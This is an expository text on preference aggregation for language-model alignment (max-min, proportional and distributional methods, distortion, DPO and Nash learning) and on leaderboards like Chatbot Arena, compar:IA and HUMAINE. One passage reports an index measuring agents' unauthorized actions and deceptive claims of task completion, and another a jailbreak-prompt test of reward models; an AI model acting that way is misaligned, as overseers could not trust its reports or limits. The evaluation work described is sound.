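The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same annotator, and needs enough comparisons to tell the groups apart. The algorithm starts with several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, refits each reward model to its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps. At each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to increase that group's reward.

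Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups. Their clustering placed every simulated annotator in the right group after four rounds. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the first group was ten times larger. In one of three tests, responses from the max-min model beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's preferences and 60% by the second's. For a model trained on the ten-to-one data with a single reward, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, but max-min training also did better for the smaller group in the other two tests.

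Group size does not affect the objective. If group 3 made up 1% of the population instead of 15%, the best mix would be the same. A developer could change the result by splitting a group in two or by setting the algorithm to find more groups.

The max-min mix also depends on the zero point of each group's utilities. Subtracting 5 from all of group 1's utilities would not change anyone's choices, but it makes group 1 look much worse off, so the share of *a* in the mix rises from 9% to 55% and that of *c* falls from 62% to 17%. A developer cannot determine the right zero from comparisons. The choice of zero does not affect which response has the highest average utility, because subtracting a constant from one group's utilities lowers every response's average equally.

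### Giving each response in proportion to its support

If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, both RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty will give that response every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that this represents the population badly and that a tiny change in opinion could reverse the model's behaviour. They want a model to give each response about as often as people rank it first. If 51% of people rank *a* first, 34% rank *b* first and 15% rank *c* first, the model would give the three responses in about those proportions.

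Comparisons do not directly show what people rank first, but they do set limits. Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each rival, so the share of people who rank it first cannot exceed its worst result against any rival. Kim and colleagues use this upper limit, *u*, to set the probabilities:

$$u(y)=\min_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z),\qquad \pi(y)=\frac{u(y)}{\sum_{z}u(z)}$$

The worst pairwise result is 51% for *a* (against *c*), 34% for *b* (against *a*) and 15% for *c* (against *b*). These upper limits on the true shares add up to 100%, so each share must equal its limit.

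The method is less accurate when the limits add up to more than 100%, which they often do. Suppose half of the population ranks three responses left, middle, right, and the other half ranks them right, middle, left. Every pair splits evenly, so each response has a limit of 50% and the model gives each one a third of the time, even though nobody ranks the middle one first. The comparisons would be the same if all six possible rankings were equally common, in which case a third would be correct. Kim and colleagues prove that with *M* responses, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every response more than 2/*M* of its proportional share.

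Their rule also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. With Borda scores, group 1 could make *a* the winner by claiming to prefer *c* to *b*, which would cut the score of *b* from 0.595 to 0.34. Under the proportional rule, a group with a share *w* of the population cannot raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + *w*)/2, whatever it reports.

Proportional representation makes more sense for a parliament, where all the members sit together, than for a chatbot whose user sees one response. Someone in group 2 would get *a*, which is worth nothing to her, about half the time. The rule also uses only people's first choices, so it doesn't count the fact that *b* is almost as good as *a* for group 1. The derivation also assumes that people choose without error. If everyone slightly preferred one of two responses and chose it 73% of the time, the model would give the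 other one 27% of the time.

Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group's favourite some fraction of its proportional share and always choose a response that wins every majority vote. They therefore add an adjustable setting that gradually shifts priority from the first aim to the second. They tested it with rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. With the setting fully towards the first aim, every film received at least 49% of its proportional share, and the recommendations won 60% of comparisons with films drawn at random. RLHF won 78% but gave some people's favourite film no chance of being recommended.

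They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on simulated preferences. On questions about favourite colours, the proportional method won 62% of comparisons with the original model and DPO won 86%. The colour that fared worst relative to its support received 9% of its proportional share under the proportional method and almost nothing under DPO. The differences were smaller with more realistic prompts, partly because the researchers had to rely on GPT-4.1 to classify the responses.

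### Keeping the spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of scores. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and the model predicts that

$$P(y\succ z)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_y-\mu_z}{\sqrt{s_y^2+s_z^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people like and others dislike should receive a wide distribution. The method needs nothing beyond anonymous comparisons, though it does need an assumption about how scores vary. The developer still has to choose a summary measure, such as the mean or a low percentile, but can make that choice after seeing where people disagree.

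Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this method on Anthropic data that mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from disagreement about the same response. The share was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The method detected the conflict between the two criteria without using information about which instructions the annotators had followed.

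They then ranked responses by the first percentile of their scores, so that a response ranked low if anyone was likely to object to it strongly. In a second version of the method, which uses a set of fixed score levels instead of a normal distribution, ranking this way reduced the share of jailbreak prompts for which the model preferred the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%. The standard reward model's rate was 25.1%, so the improvement came from using a low percentile and not from the distributions alone. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

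The spread does not measure how much people have at stake. If group 3's utility for *b* falls from 0 to −20, the comparisons and the fitted distributions stay the same. Annotators' mistakes can also widen a distribution, since the method does not distinguish them from real disagreement.

### Different responses for different users

A developer may not need one aggregate. If the model can infer a user's group, it can give *a* to group 1, *b* to group 2 and *c* to group 3, and everyone gets a response worth 10. It then doesn't matter whether group 3 values *b* at 0 or −20, because nobody in that group receives it.

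*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) adapts Nash learning to the fact that real groups overlap and their members disagree. The algorithm keeps a mix of responses for each group, and a user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted average of their mixes. Each new comparison updates the mixes of all the annotator's groups. The paper proves that, with enough data, no group's average member much prefers any fixed mix of responses to the model's. The algorithm needs only one comparison per annotator, but the developer must know each annotator's groups during training and each user's groups when the model is in use. Reaching a given accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of the population takes about ten times as many annotators overall as for a group that makes up 10%.

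They tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training it on simulated comparisons and measuring utility with the ratings themselves. For the group that each method served worst, the best single mix would have provided 8% more utility than the personalized one, 12% more than choosing coffees at random, and 28% more than ordinary Nash learning. Ordinary Nash learning, which learns one mix for everybody, therefore left the worst-served group worse off than random choice did. Personalization also did better in a second test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted various personas to rate six answers to why the sky is blue. Neither test involved training a language model.

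Personalization works best when a response affects only its reader. If a user asks for help writing a hostile message to a neighbour, the neighbour's preferences matter too, and tailoring the response to the user's group does not take them into account. Personalization also changes the estimand, because the developer is now evaluating a rule for choosing responses and has to report how well it serves each group and how often it assigns people to the wrong one.

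The table compares the methods in the three-group example, with error-free choices and no penalty on drift. It omits distributional preference learning because that method's result depends on which summary of the distributions the developer uses.

| Method | What the model gives | Average utility | Worst-off group's utility | Data needed beyond anonymous comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | *b* | 7.99 | 0 | None |
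| Nash learning | *a* | 5.70 | 0 | None |
| Maximizing average utility | *b* | 7.99 | 0 | Strength of each person's preferences |
| Max-min training | 9% *a*, 29% *b*, 62% *c* | 6.60 | 6.60 | Several comparisons per identified annotator; a common scale for the groups' scores |
| Proportional alignment | 51% *a*, 34% *b*, 15% *c* | 6.54 | 3.54 | None |
| Personalization | Each group's favourite | 10 | 10 | Group membership, in training and in use |

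### Distortion: how much average utility a method can lose

Economists often defend average utility with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, suppose individuals and society both choose rationally between gambles, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Society must then rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. Since comparisons do not reveal that sum, a developer who accepts the argument will want to know how far a method can fall short of maximizing it.

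Gölz and colleagues measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, at worst, the method achieves half of the best possible average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers *y* to *z* with probability σ(*k*(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))), where *k* describes how consistently people choose. At *k* = 4.6, someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons.

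With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(k)=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is about 2.34 at *k* = 4.6. To see why, suppose that 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every pair of responses then splits evenly, so the comparisons give no clue as to which response is special. But its average utility is 0.0229, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, and a method that can only guess will rarely find it.

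Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. Their proof uses the fact that, for any utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(k(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;k\left(\tfrac14 u-\ell v\right),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(k)-\frac12}{k}$$

Let *u* be a person's utility for a response from the Nash mix, and *v* her utility for one from the mix with the highest average utility. No permitted mix beats the Nash mix, so the left side is at least zero on average. The average of *u*/4 is therefore at least the average of ℓ*v*, so the ratio of average *v* to average *u* is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals *D*(*k*).

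| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | *D*(*k*) | *D*(*k*), for any starting model and any sampling distribution |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about *k* when *k* is large; at most *D*(*k*)² | Can grow exponentially with *k* if the sampling distribution differs from the starting model; no bound if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently |

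*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers the upper bound for Borda's rule, and so for RLHF without a limit on drift, from *D*(*k*)² to 2*D*(*k*) in a slightly narrower model. At *k* = 4.6, the bound falls from about 5.5 to 4.7.

The exponential growth comes from the dependence on which responses are sampled. Suppose 96% of people value response *f* at 1, *d* at 0.22 and *e* at 0, while the other 4% value *e* at 1 and the other two at 0. At *k* = 4.6, people choose *d* over *e* about 70% of the time, and *d* has five times the average utility. But if 99% of the sampled responses are *f*, the scores of *d* and *e* depend almost entirely on how they do against *f*. Response *e* wins 4.9% of those comparisons and *d* wins 4.6%, so RLHF ranks *e* higher. If the starting model rarely gives *f*, and the limit on drift keeps *f* rare, training will mostly replace *d* with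 *e*. Gölz and colleagues do not know how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the starting model, which is closer to how InstructGPT's developers collected their data.

These results are all theoretical and concern the worst population for each method. In the three-group example with error-free choices, RLHF gives the response with the highest average utility and Nash learning does not. Nash learning also has no useful guarantee there, because *D*(*k*) grows without limit as choices become more consistent. If we divide the utilities by 10 and let people choose with *k* = 4.6, members of group 1 often pick *b* over *a* because they value the two almost equally. Response *b* then beats *a* by 55% to 45%, so Nash learning also gives *b*. Some inconsistency in people's choices can help because it reveals a little about how strong their preferences are.

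### What one annotator can change

In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) treated DPO and Nash learning as voting rules that turn a starting model and a set of rankings into new probabilities, and asked whether each method meets some basic requirements. A computer checked all their proofs. They then looked for violations in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of rankings. In each set, an average of about 17 people ranked four responses. The starting models' probabilities came from real language models.

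One requirement is that a response should not become less likely because someone ranks it higher. DPO always meets this requirement. Nash learning meets it only if the penalty β is at least 1/8 when everyone ranks all the responses, or at least 3/8 when some rankings are incomplete. Munos and colleagues used penalties between 0.005 and 0.02. In one Coval-based case with β = 0.01, a response's probability fell from 59% to 45% because one person ranked it higher.

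Adding an annotator who ranks a response first should not make that response less likely either, but this can happen with both methods at any penalty. In one example, adding such an annotator reduced a response's probability from 87% to 27% under DPO with β = 0.1. A ranking adds the most points to its top response's Borda score, so a rule that uses those scores directly, as IPO does, avoids the problem. DPO ranks responses in the same order as Borda scores when all pairs are equally common, but it calculates the gaps between responses differently. The new annotator's ranking of the other responses can therefore help one of them more than it helps her favourite. In the example above, the starting model gave one response almost all of the probability. With a starting model that gave all four responses equal probability, Holliday and colleagues found only negligible violations by DPO.

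They also measured how common the violations were among sets of rankings in which one person could change a response's probability by at least a percentage point. There were 13 to 332 such sets, depending on the method and settings. Under Nash learning, moving a response up in a ranking lowered its probability in about 5% of the sets at β = 0.01 and in none at β = 0.1. Under DPO with β = 0.1, adding an annotator shifted the probability in the wrong direction in 14% to 20% of the sets.

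When a developer trains on one group's rankings and then on another's, the order can also matter. DPO gives the same result in either order if each stage uses the previous stage's model as its reference, but Nash learning may not. With β = 0.01, at least 18% of all CoVal sets could be divided into two groups for which the order changed the result by a percentage point or more, and the typical change was large. In one case, the model was almost certain to give one response under one order and a different response under the other. A developer who trains in stages with Nash learning would have to include the order when describing the summary measure.

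Holliday and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen and Mistral on these rankings. The DPO models closely matched the theory, and they shifted the wrong way after a new annotator was added in nearly all the cases where the theory predicted it. Models trained with a standard implementation of Nash learning usually came close to the theory but sometimes missed badly. When annotators strongly supported a response that the starting model almost never gave, the equilibrium made that response nearly certain, but training sometimes moved the model towards a different response that had been more likely at the start. Changing the training settings did not fix this. In those cases, the Nash equilibrium describes the developer's target but not the trained model's behavior.

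## Chatbot Arena: a ranking from volunteers' votes

Developers also use comparisons to rank finished models. The best-known ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at UC Berkeley launched in 2023. It became a company called LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026 and reported at the time that it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard, which it says shows the model that is "best at everyday chat". The company earns money from the developers it ranks, among others. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

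### From votes to scores

According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for the one that better fits their needs. The visitor can also declare a tie or vote that both responses are bad. Arena's *FAQ* adds that the models' names appear only after the vote, that votes cast once the names are visible do not count, and that people may vote as often as they like.

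On the text leaderboard, people vote on responses to their own prompts. This is an advantage over the InstructGPT study, whose labelers had to guess what a stranger wanted.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model has a single score *s*, whatever the prompt. It uses a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

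In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1,520. The formula gives Carbon a 51% chance of winning a vote against Argon and a 78% chance against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points.

The formula doesn't include ties, although they made up more than a third of the votes in earlier data. The leaderboard's original code counted both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. A voter who found both responses excellent therefore had the same effect on the scores as one who found both useless. A model can get a high score because people prefer it to its rivals, even if they aren't satisfied with it.

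### The estimand behind the score

Arena publishes its rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* and logs changes in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Together, these documents specify much of the estimand.

| Attribute | What Arena states | What a reader has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Named models, often with a reasoning setting such as "High" | The standing instructions each model received |
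| Population: people | Anyone who visits and votes | Who the voters are and whom they represent; frequent voters count for more |
| Population: prompts | Whatever visitors write, after filtering | Any wider set of prompts to which the ranking applies |
| Population: pairs | At least one publicly available model in each pair; roughly equal sampling, then reweighting | The mix of opponents behind each score |
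| Variable | The prompt writer's choice between two anonymous responses | What voters look for, and whether they check facts |
| Intercurrent events | Removal of votes when a prompt tries to reveal a model's identity | The handling of refusals and of visitors who leave without voting |
| Summary measure | A Bradley–Terry score, a rank, and the range of ranks that the margins of error allow | The weight of ties |

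The entry for treatment has changed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the rules, let a provider choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The later version removes that sentence and adds no rule in its place.

Neither version has a rule for refusals. A refusal presumably counts as a response like any other and loses when the voter wanted an answer. In clinical trials this is called a composite strategy, because the refusal becomes part of the outcome. It seems sensible for ranking chatbots, but the reader has to infer it.

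Arena's filters serve different purposes. One removes conversations in which the user asks something like "What is your name?", less than 4% of all votes, because a voter who knows the model is no longer comparing anonymous models. Another limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes and changes the population of prompts. If thousands of visitors open with the same greeting, the filtered data give that greeting less weight than it has in actual use. Since September 2025 Arena has also removed the votes of people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, on the grounds that they vote arbitrarily.

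The population changed again in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from the 10% of ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into comparisons. Arena disclosed that the prompts in these chats tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding. Visitors who skip the vote drop out of the data, so the data contain only choices of one response over the other. Arena also found that these voters favoured the response on the left, and that models from the company behind the earlier part of the chat had an advantage, so it added a term to the regression for each effect. Arena's disclosure is better than most developers', but a score from April and a score from December estimate somewhat different quantities under the same name.

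### Unequal sampling and "unbiased" scores

Arena shows some models more often than others. In its April rules, it mentioned extra sampling for new and leading models. In both versions, Arena claims that the scores "remain unbiased" whatever sampling probabilities it uses, because the regression gives less weight to battles that appear more often.

As with reward models, that claim holds if votes follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they do not, the weights determine which mix of opponents a score averages over. Reweighting can make the mix independent of how often Arena showed each model, but it cannot make the mix the right one, because Arena's list still includes models such as LLaMA 13B, from 2023, that few people would now consider using.

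Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that leaderboards share two problems with reward models. An entry that beats every other in direct comparisons may not rank first, and adding a duplicate of one entry can change the order of the others.

The ranking can also be less accurate when some models receive more votes than others. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes how researchers fitted several rating systems to part of two voting datasets and checked the rankings against win rates in the rest. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results when they were uneven. Arena introduced its current reweighting in July 2025, the same month as the article, so the finding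 may not apply to the scores it publishes now.

### Adjusting for style

In 2024 many users wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard, suspected that voters were rewarding long and heavily formatted responses. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes its solution, which was to add four terms to the regression:

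$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4\big)$$

Here β is a model's strength, and each *z* measures how the two responses differ in one respect: length, number of headers, number of bold passages, and number of lists. LMSYS computed each difference as

$$z=\text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\right)$$

where *f* is the length or the count. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before normalization, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The regression estimates the βs and γs together from all the votes, and the leaderboard then ranks models by β alone.

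Length affected votes the most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalizing gives each difference a standard deviation of one, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the votes between two equally strong models. That is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on Arena's scale.

Suppose a model wins 55% of its votes against a rival and its responses are always longer by that amount. Its log-odds of winning are 0.20, and subtracting 0.249 leaves −0.05, so the adjusted scores would predict that it wins 49% of the time at equal length. The rival would then rank higher.

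The adjustment moved several well-known models. The ranks below include ties.

| Model | Original rank | Length adjusted | Formatting adjusted | Both adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

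ChatGPT-4o stayed first throughout. On the harder prompts, the full adjustment raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first. LMSYS also reported in its announcement that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it ranked sixth on the overall leaderboard both before and after the full adjustment.

The two versions of the score have different estimands. The original estimates how often voters prefer a model's responses as written. The adjusted version estimates how often voters would prefer that model's responses if both responses in each comparison had the same length and formatting. This is a hypothetical strategy, like the trial product estimand in PIONEER 1. Arena has few votes comparing a terse model with a wordy one when their responses match in length and formatting, so the adjusted estimate relies on a regression to predict those votes.

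LMSYS calls length a confounder, though it acknowledges that the label is partly a matter of interpretation. A confounder usually means something that affects both which treatment someone receives and the outcome. Arena picks the models before either response exists, so response length cannot influence which model a visitor gets. The model determines the length, which then influences the vote. Adjusting for length therefore removes one way a model earns votes, and whether to do that depends on the question being asked.

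The scenario also needs more detail, as hypothetical scenarios in drug trials often do. A developer could make two responses equally long by cutting the longer one or expanding the shorter one, and these would change the content in different ways. LMSYS concedes that its analysis is observational and that longer responses may have more substance, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step. It planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length and formatting directly. Claude 3 Opus ranked eighth, tenth or fourteenth depending on which features LMSYS adjusted for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and how positive or negative a response sounds to the list of features.

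The original score suits people who will use a chatbot with its default settings, because they will read responses at the length the model writes them, and a clear layout is part of what makes a response useful. The adjusted score suits a company that will set the length and format itself, or a researcher who wants to know whether a new model is more capable or just wordier. The adjustment also makes it harder for developers to raise a model's ranking by training it to write more.

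Arena now shows style-adjusted scores by default for text, so the 51% and 78% above are predictions for responses of equal style. It switched the search leaderboard back to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores in August 2025, after noticing that style affects votes differently there. The two leaderboards therefore have different estimands.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The team began investigating after noticing that Arena was showing Cohere's open model Aya Expanse less often than proprietary models, according to a passage that Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted on his blog.

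Their main complaint was about private testing. Arena let providers enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores, and withdraw any they did not want to publish. Singh and colleagues identified 27 variants that Meta had tested privately before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The version Meta released was different from the one it promoted with a high Arena score. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Willison that the released model had not been tuned for the leaderboard, "so it's further down".

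They also found large differences in how often models were sampled, with those from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta appearing more often than others. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To measure the effect of training on such data, they trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

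The operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that larger companies submit more because they develop more. They also objected to an experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and received scores of 1,069 and 1,054. The operators attributed the difference to chance because the margins of error were about 27 and 20 points.

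They were right that the two scores are compatible with a single true value. But a provider who is allowed to publish only the better of two scores benefits from this kind of chance, and the dispute is over how much. If scores vary around a common average with a standard deviation of *d*, the best of 20 will be about 1.87*d* above the average, and the best of 50 about 2.25*d*. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of 100 points from 20 variants, which implies a *d* of about 53. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the 100-point gain came entirely from the assumed spread. Arena reported that its own simulation with identical variants gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That implies a *d* of about 5.

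For identical models, the operators' figure is much more realistic, because chance has little effect on a score based on 3,000 votes. Scores can vary more when the variants differ, and part of the gain is then real, because Arena's voters do prefer the chosen variant to the others. In November 2026, even 11 more points would have moved Claude Fable 5.2 from eighth place to third.

Collecting new votes is the best remedy for lucky scores. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its public release, although the rules do not specify whether Arena then discards the earlier votes. If Arena ranks a model before release, the provider must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. New votes would not remove the advantage of training on Arena data, because that training may really make a model better at the kinds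 of prompts Arena's visitors write without making it better at others.

### Arena prompts and ordinary use

Whether Arena's prompts resemble "everyday chat" is therefore a question about the target population. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) counted 3,086,586 text votes on prompts about software and IT, 33% of the total. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that only 4.2% of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans concerned computer programming. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations.

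The categories do not match exactly, since a question about a broken printer counts as IT but not as programming. Many programmers also work in separate coding tools, which a study of ChatGPT's consumer plans would miss. But these differences are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. Arena attracts people who enjoy testing models, and they seem to ask a lot of coding questions.

The mix can decide close contests. In November, Claude Opus 4.6 on its high setting led the newer Claude Fable 5.2 by one point on the overall leaderboard. On software prompts it scored 1,537, while Fable 5.2 was outside the top fifteen and so had at most 1,527. If we treat the overall lead as an average over the two kinds of prompts, weighted by votes, then

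$$1\approx 0.33\times 10+0.67\,x$$

and *x*, the lead of Opus 4.6 on all other prompts, is about −3.5. With software at 4.2% of prompts, as in the ChatGPT study, Fable 5.2 would lead by about 3 points. A Bradley–Terry score is not exactly such an average, and gaps this small may well be due to chance. The calculation still shows that the published order of these two models depends on how much Arena's visitors ask about software.

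A developer who wanted a ranking for ordinary users could reweight the votes to match the mix of topics in the ChatGPT study. But the votes would still come from enthusiasts, who may ask different questions from ordinary users even on the same topic, such as cooking, and may prefer different answers.

In October 2026, Arena also introduced an "Alignment Index", which ranks models working as agents by how often they take unauthorized actions, make false attributions or deceptively report a task as complete. A model could do well on that index and badly in the votes, but an announcement might cite a good result on either as evidence that a model is aligned.

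### Votes from a different public: compar:IA

The results also depend on the language of the prompts. Khalaf and colleagues divided Arena votes into four groups by language and looked for the mix of models that no other mix beats, which is also the target of Nash learning without a penalty. For the pooled votes, the answer was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, but that model did noticeably worse with some language groups. When they instead maximized the win rate in the group that fared worst, they got a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. A single ranking did not show these differences because it weighted each language by its share of the votes.

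The French government runs compar:IA, which AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes as an open-source service for collecting large-scale preference data, mostly in French. Its visitors also write their own prompts and compare two anonymous models. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy each response used.

Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral, came first in compar:IA's first ranking, published in November 2025. On Arena's November 2026 list, it is 69 places below Gemini 2.5 Pro and three below Gemini 2.5 Flash, both also from 2025. The difference between the rankings is not evidence that the French one was rigged, although some commentators took its result as a sign of that. French speakers may prefer Mistral's French, which would be a useful finding for a ministry choosing a chatbot. The two sites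 also offer different sets of models and attract different visitors, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of language.

Voters on both sites are self-selected. A ranking of French-language votes therefore does not estimate what the French population prefers, unless the site's operators know who voted and weight the votes accordingly, as the HUMAINE project does with census data.

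## HUMAINE: a ranking weighted to the census

HUMAINE is a public ranking of language models from Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online research. Prolific's researchers recruited participants by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to reflect the US and UK populations, whereas Arena counts the votes of whoever visits its site.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 participants and 28 models. Each participant picked a topic and talked to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns. The median conversation had six turns. Each message went to both models, because in separate conversations participants would soon have asked different follow-up questions, for example if one model gave a brief answer and the other wrote a tutorial. This makes the comparison fairer but less natural,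 since a question about something only one model mentioned also goes to the other.

Participants then chose the better model, or declared a tie, on five questions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation, trust and safety, and the overall winner. The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities. A factor analysis showed that people hardly distinguished many of these qualities, so the researchers merged them. The main study produced 119,890 judgements, five for each of about 24,000 comparisons.

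The participants came from 22 overlapping groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. The researchers recruited similar numbers for each group, so small groups had enough people to analyse but were overrepresented in the sample.

### From the panel to the population

Post-stratification corrects for this by weighting each group's result by its share of the target population. For example, a study might recruit equal numbers from three age groups to compare models A and B.

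| Age | Prefer A | Share of sample | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60% | 33.3% | 25% |
| 35–54 | 50% | 33.3% | 35% |
| 55 and over | 42% | 33.3% | 40% |

In the sample, 50.7% prefer A. With the population's weights the figure is

$$0.25\times 60\%+0.35\times 50\%+0.40\times 42\%=49.3\%$$

so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind.

Results from small groups are noisy, so HUMAINE uses a hierarchical model, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall result, and moves it further when the group has less data. Suppose 50% of people overall prefer A, and groups typically differ from that by about 5 points. If 60% of the 100 people in one group prefer A, the standard error is also about 5 points, so the best estimate for the group is about halfway between the two results, at 55%. With 400 people and the same 60% result, it would be about 58%.

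Petrova and colleagues apply this to models' skills instead of percentages. For a participant comparing A and B on one of the five questions, they calculate A's advantage η and the chance of each result:

$$\eta=(\theta_A-\theta_B)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(\Delta u_A-\Delta u_B),\qquad P(A)=\frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

Here θ is a model's baseline skill, and Δ*u* is the sum of three adjustments to it, for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps their sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. The number ν measures how readily people declare ties on that question. Two equal models tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), so a tie rate of 10% implies a ν of about 0.22.

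Suppose A has a baseline lead of 0.1, and age shifts the gap between the models by +0.4 for young people and −0.4 for older people. If we ignore ethnicity and politics, a young participant would choose A 60% of the time and B 31%, while an older one would choose A 39% and B 51%.

To rank the models for the whole population, the researchers average the adjustments using census weights and add the result to each model's baseline skill. They then calculate each model's expected total score from one contest with each of the other 27, counting a win as one point and a tie as half.

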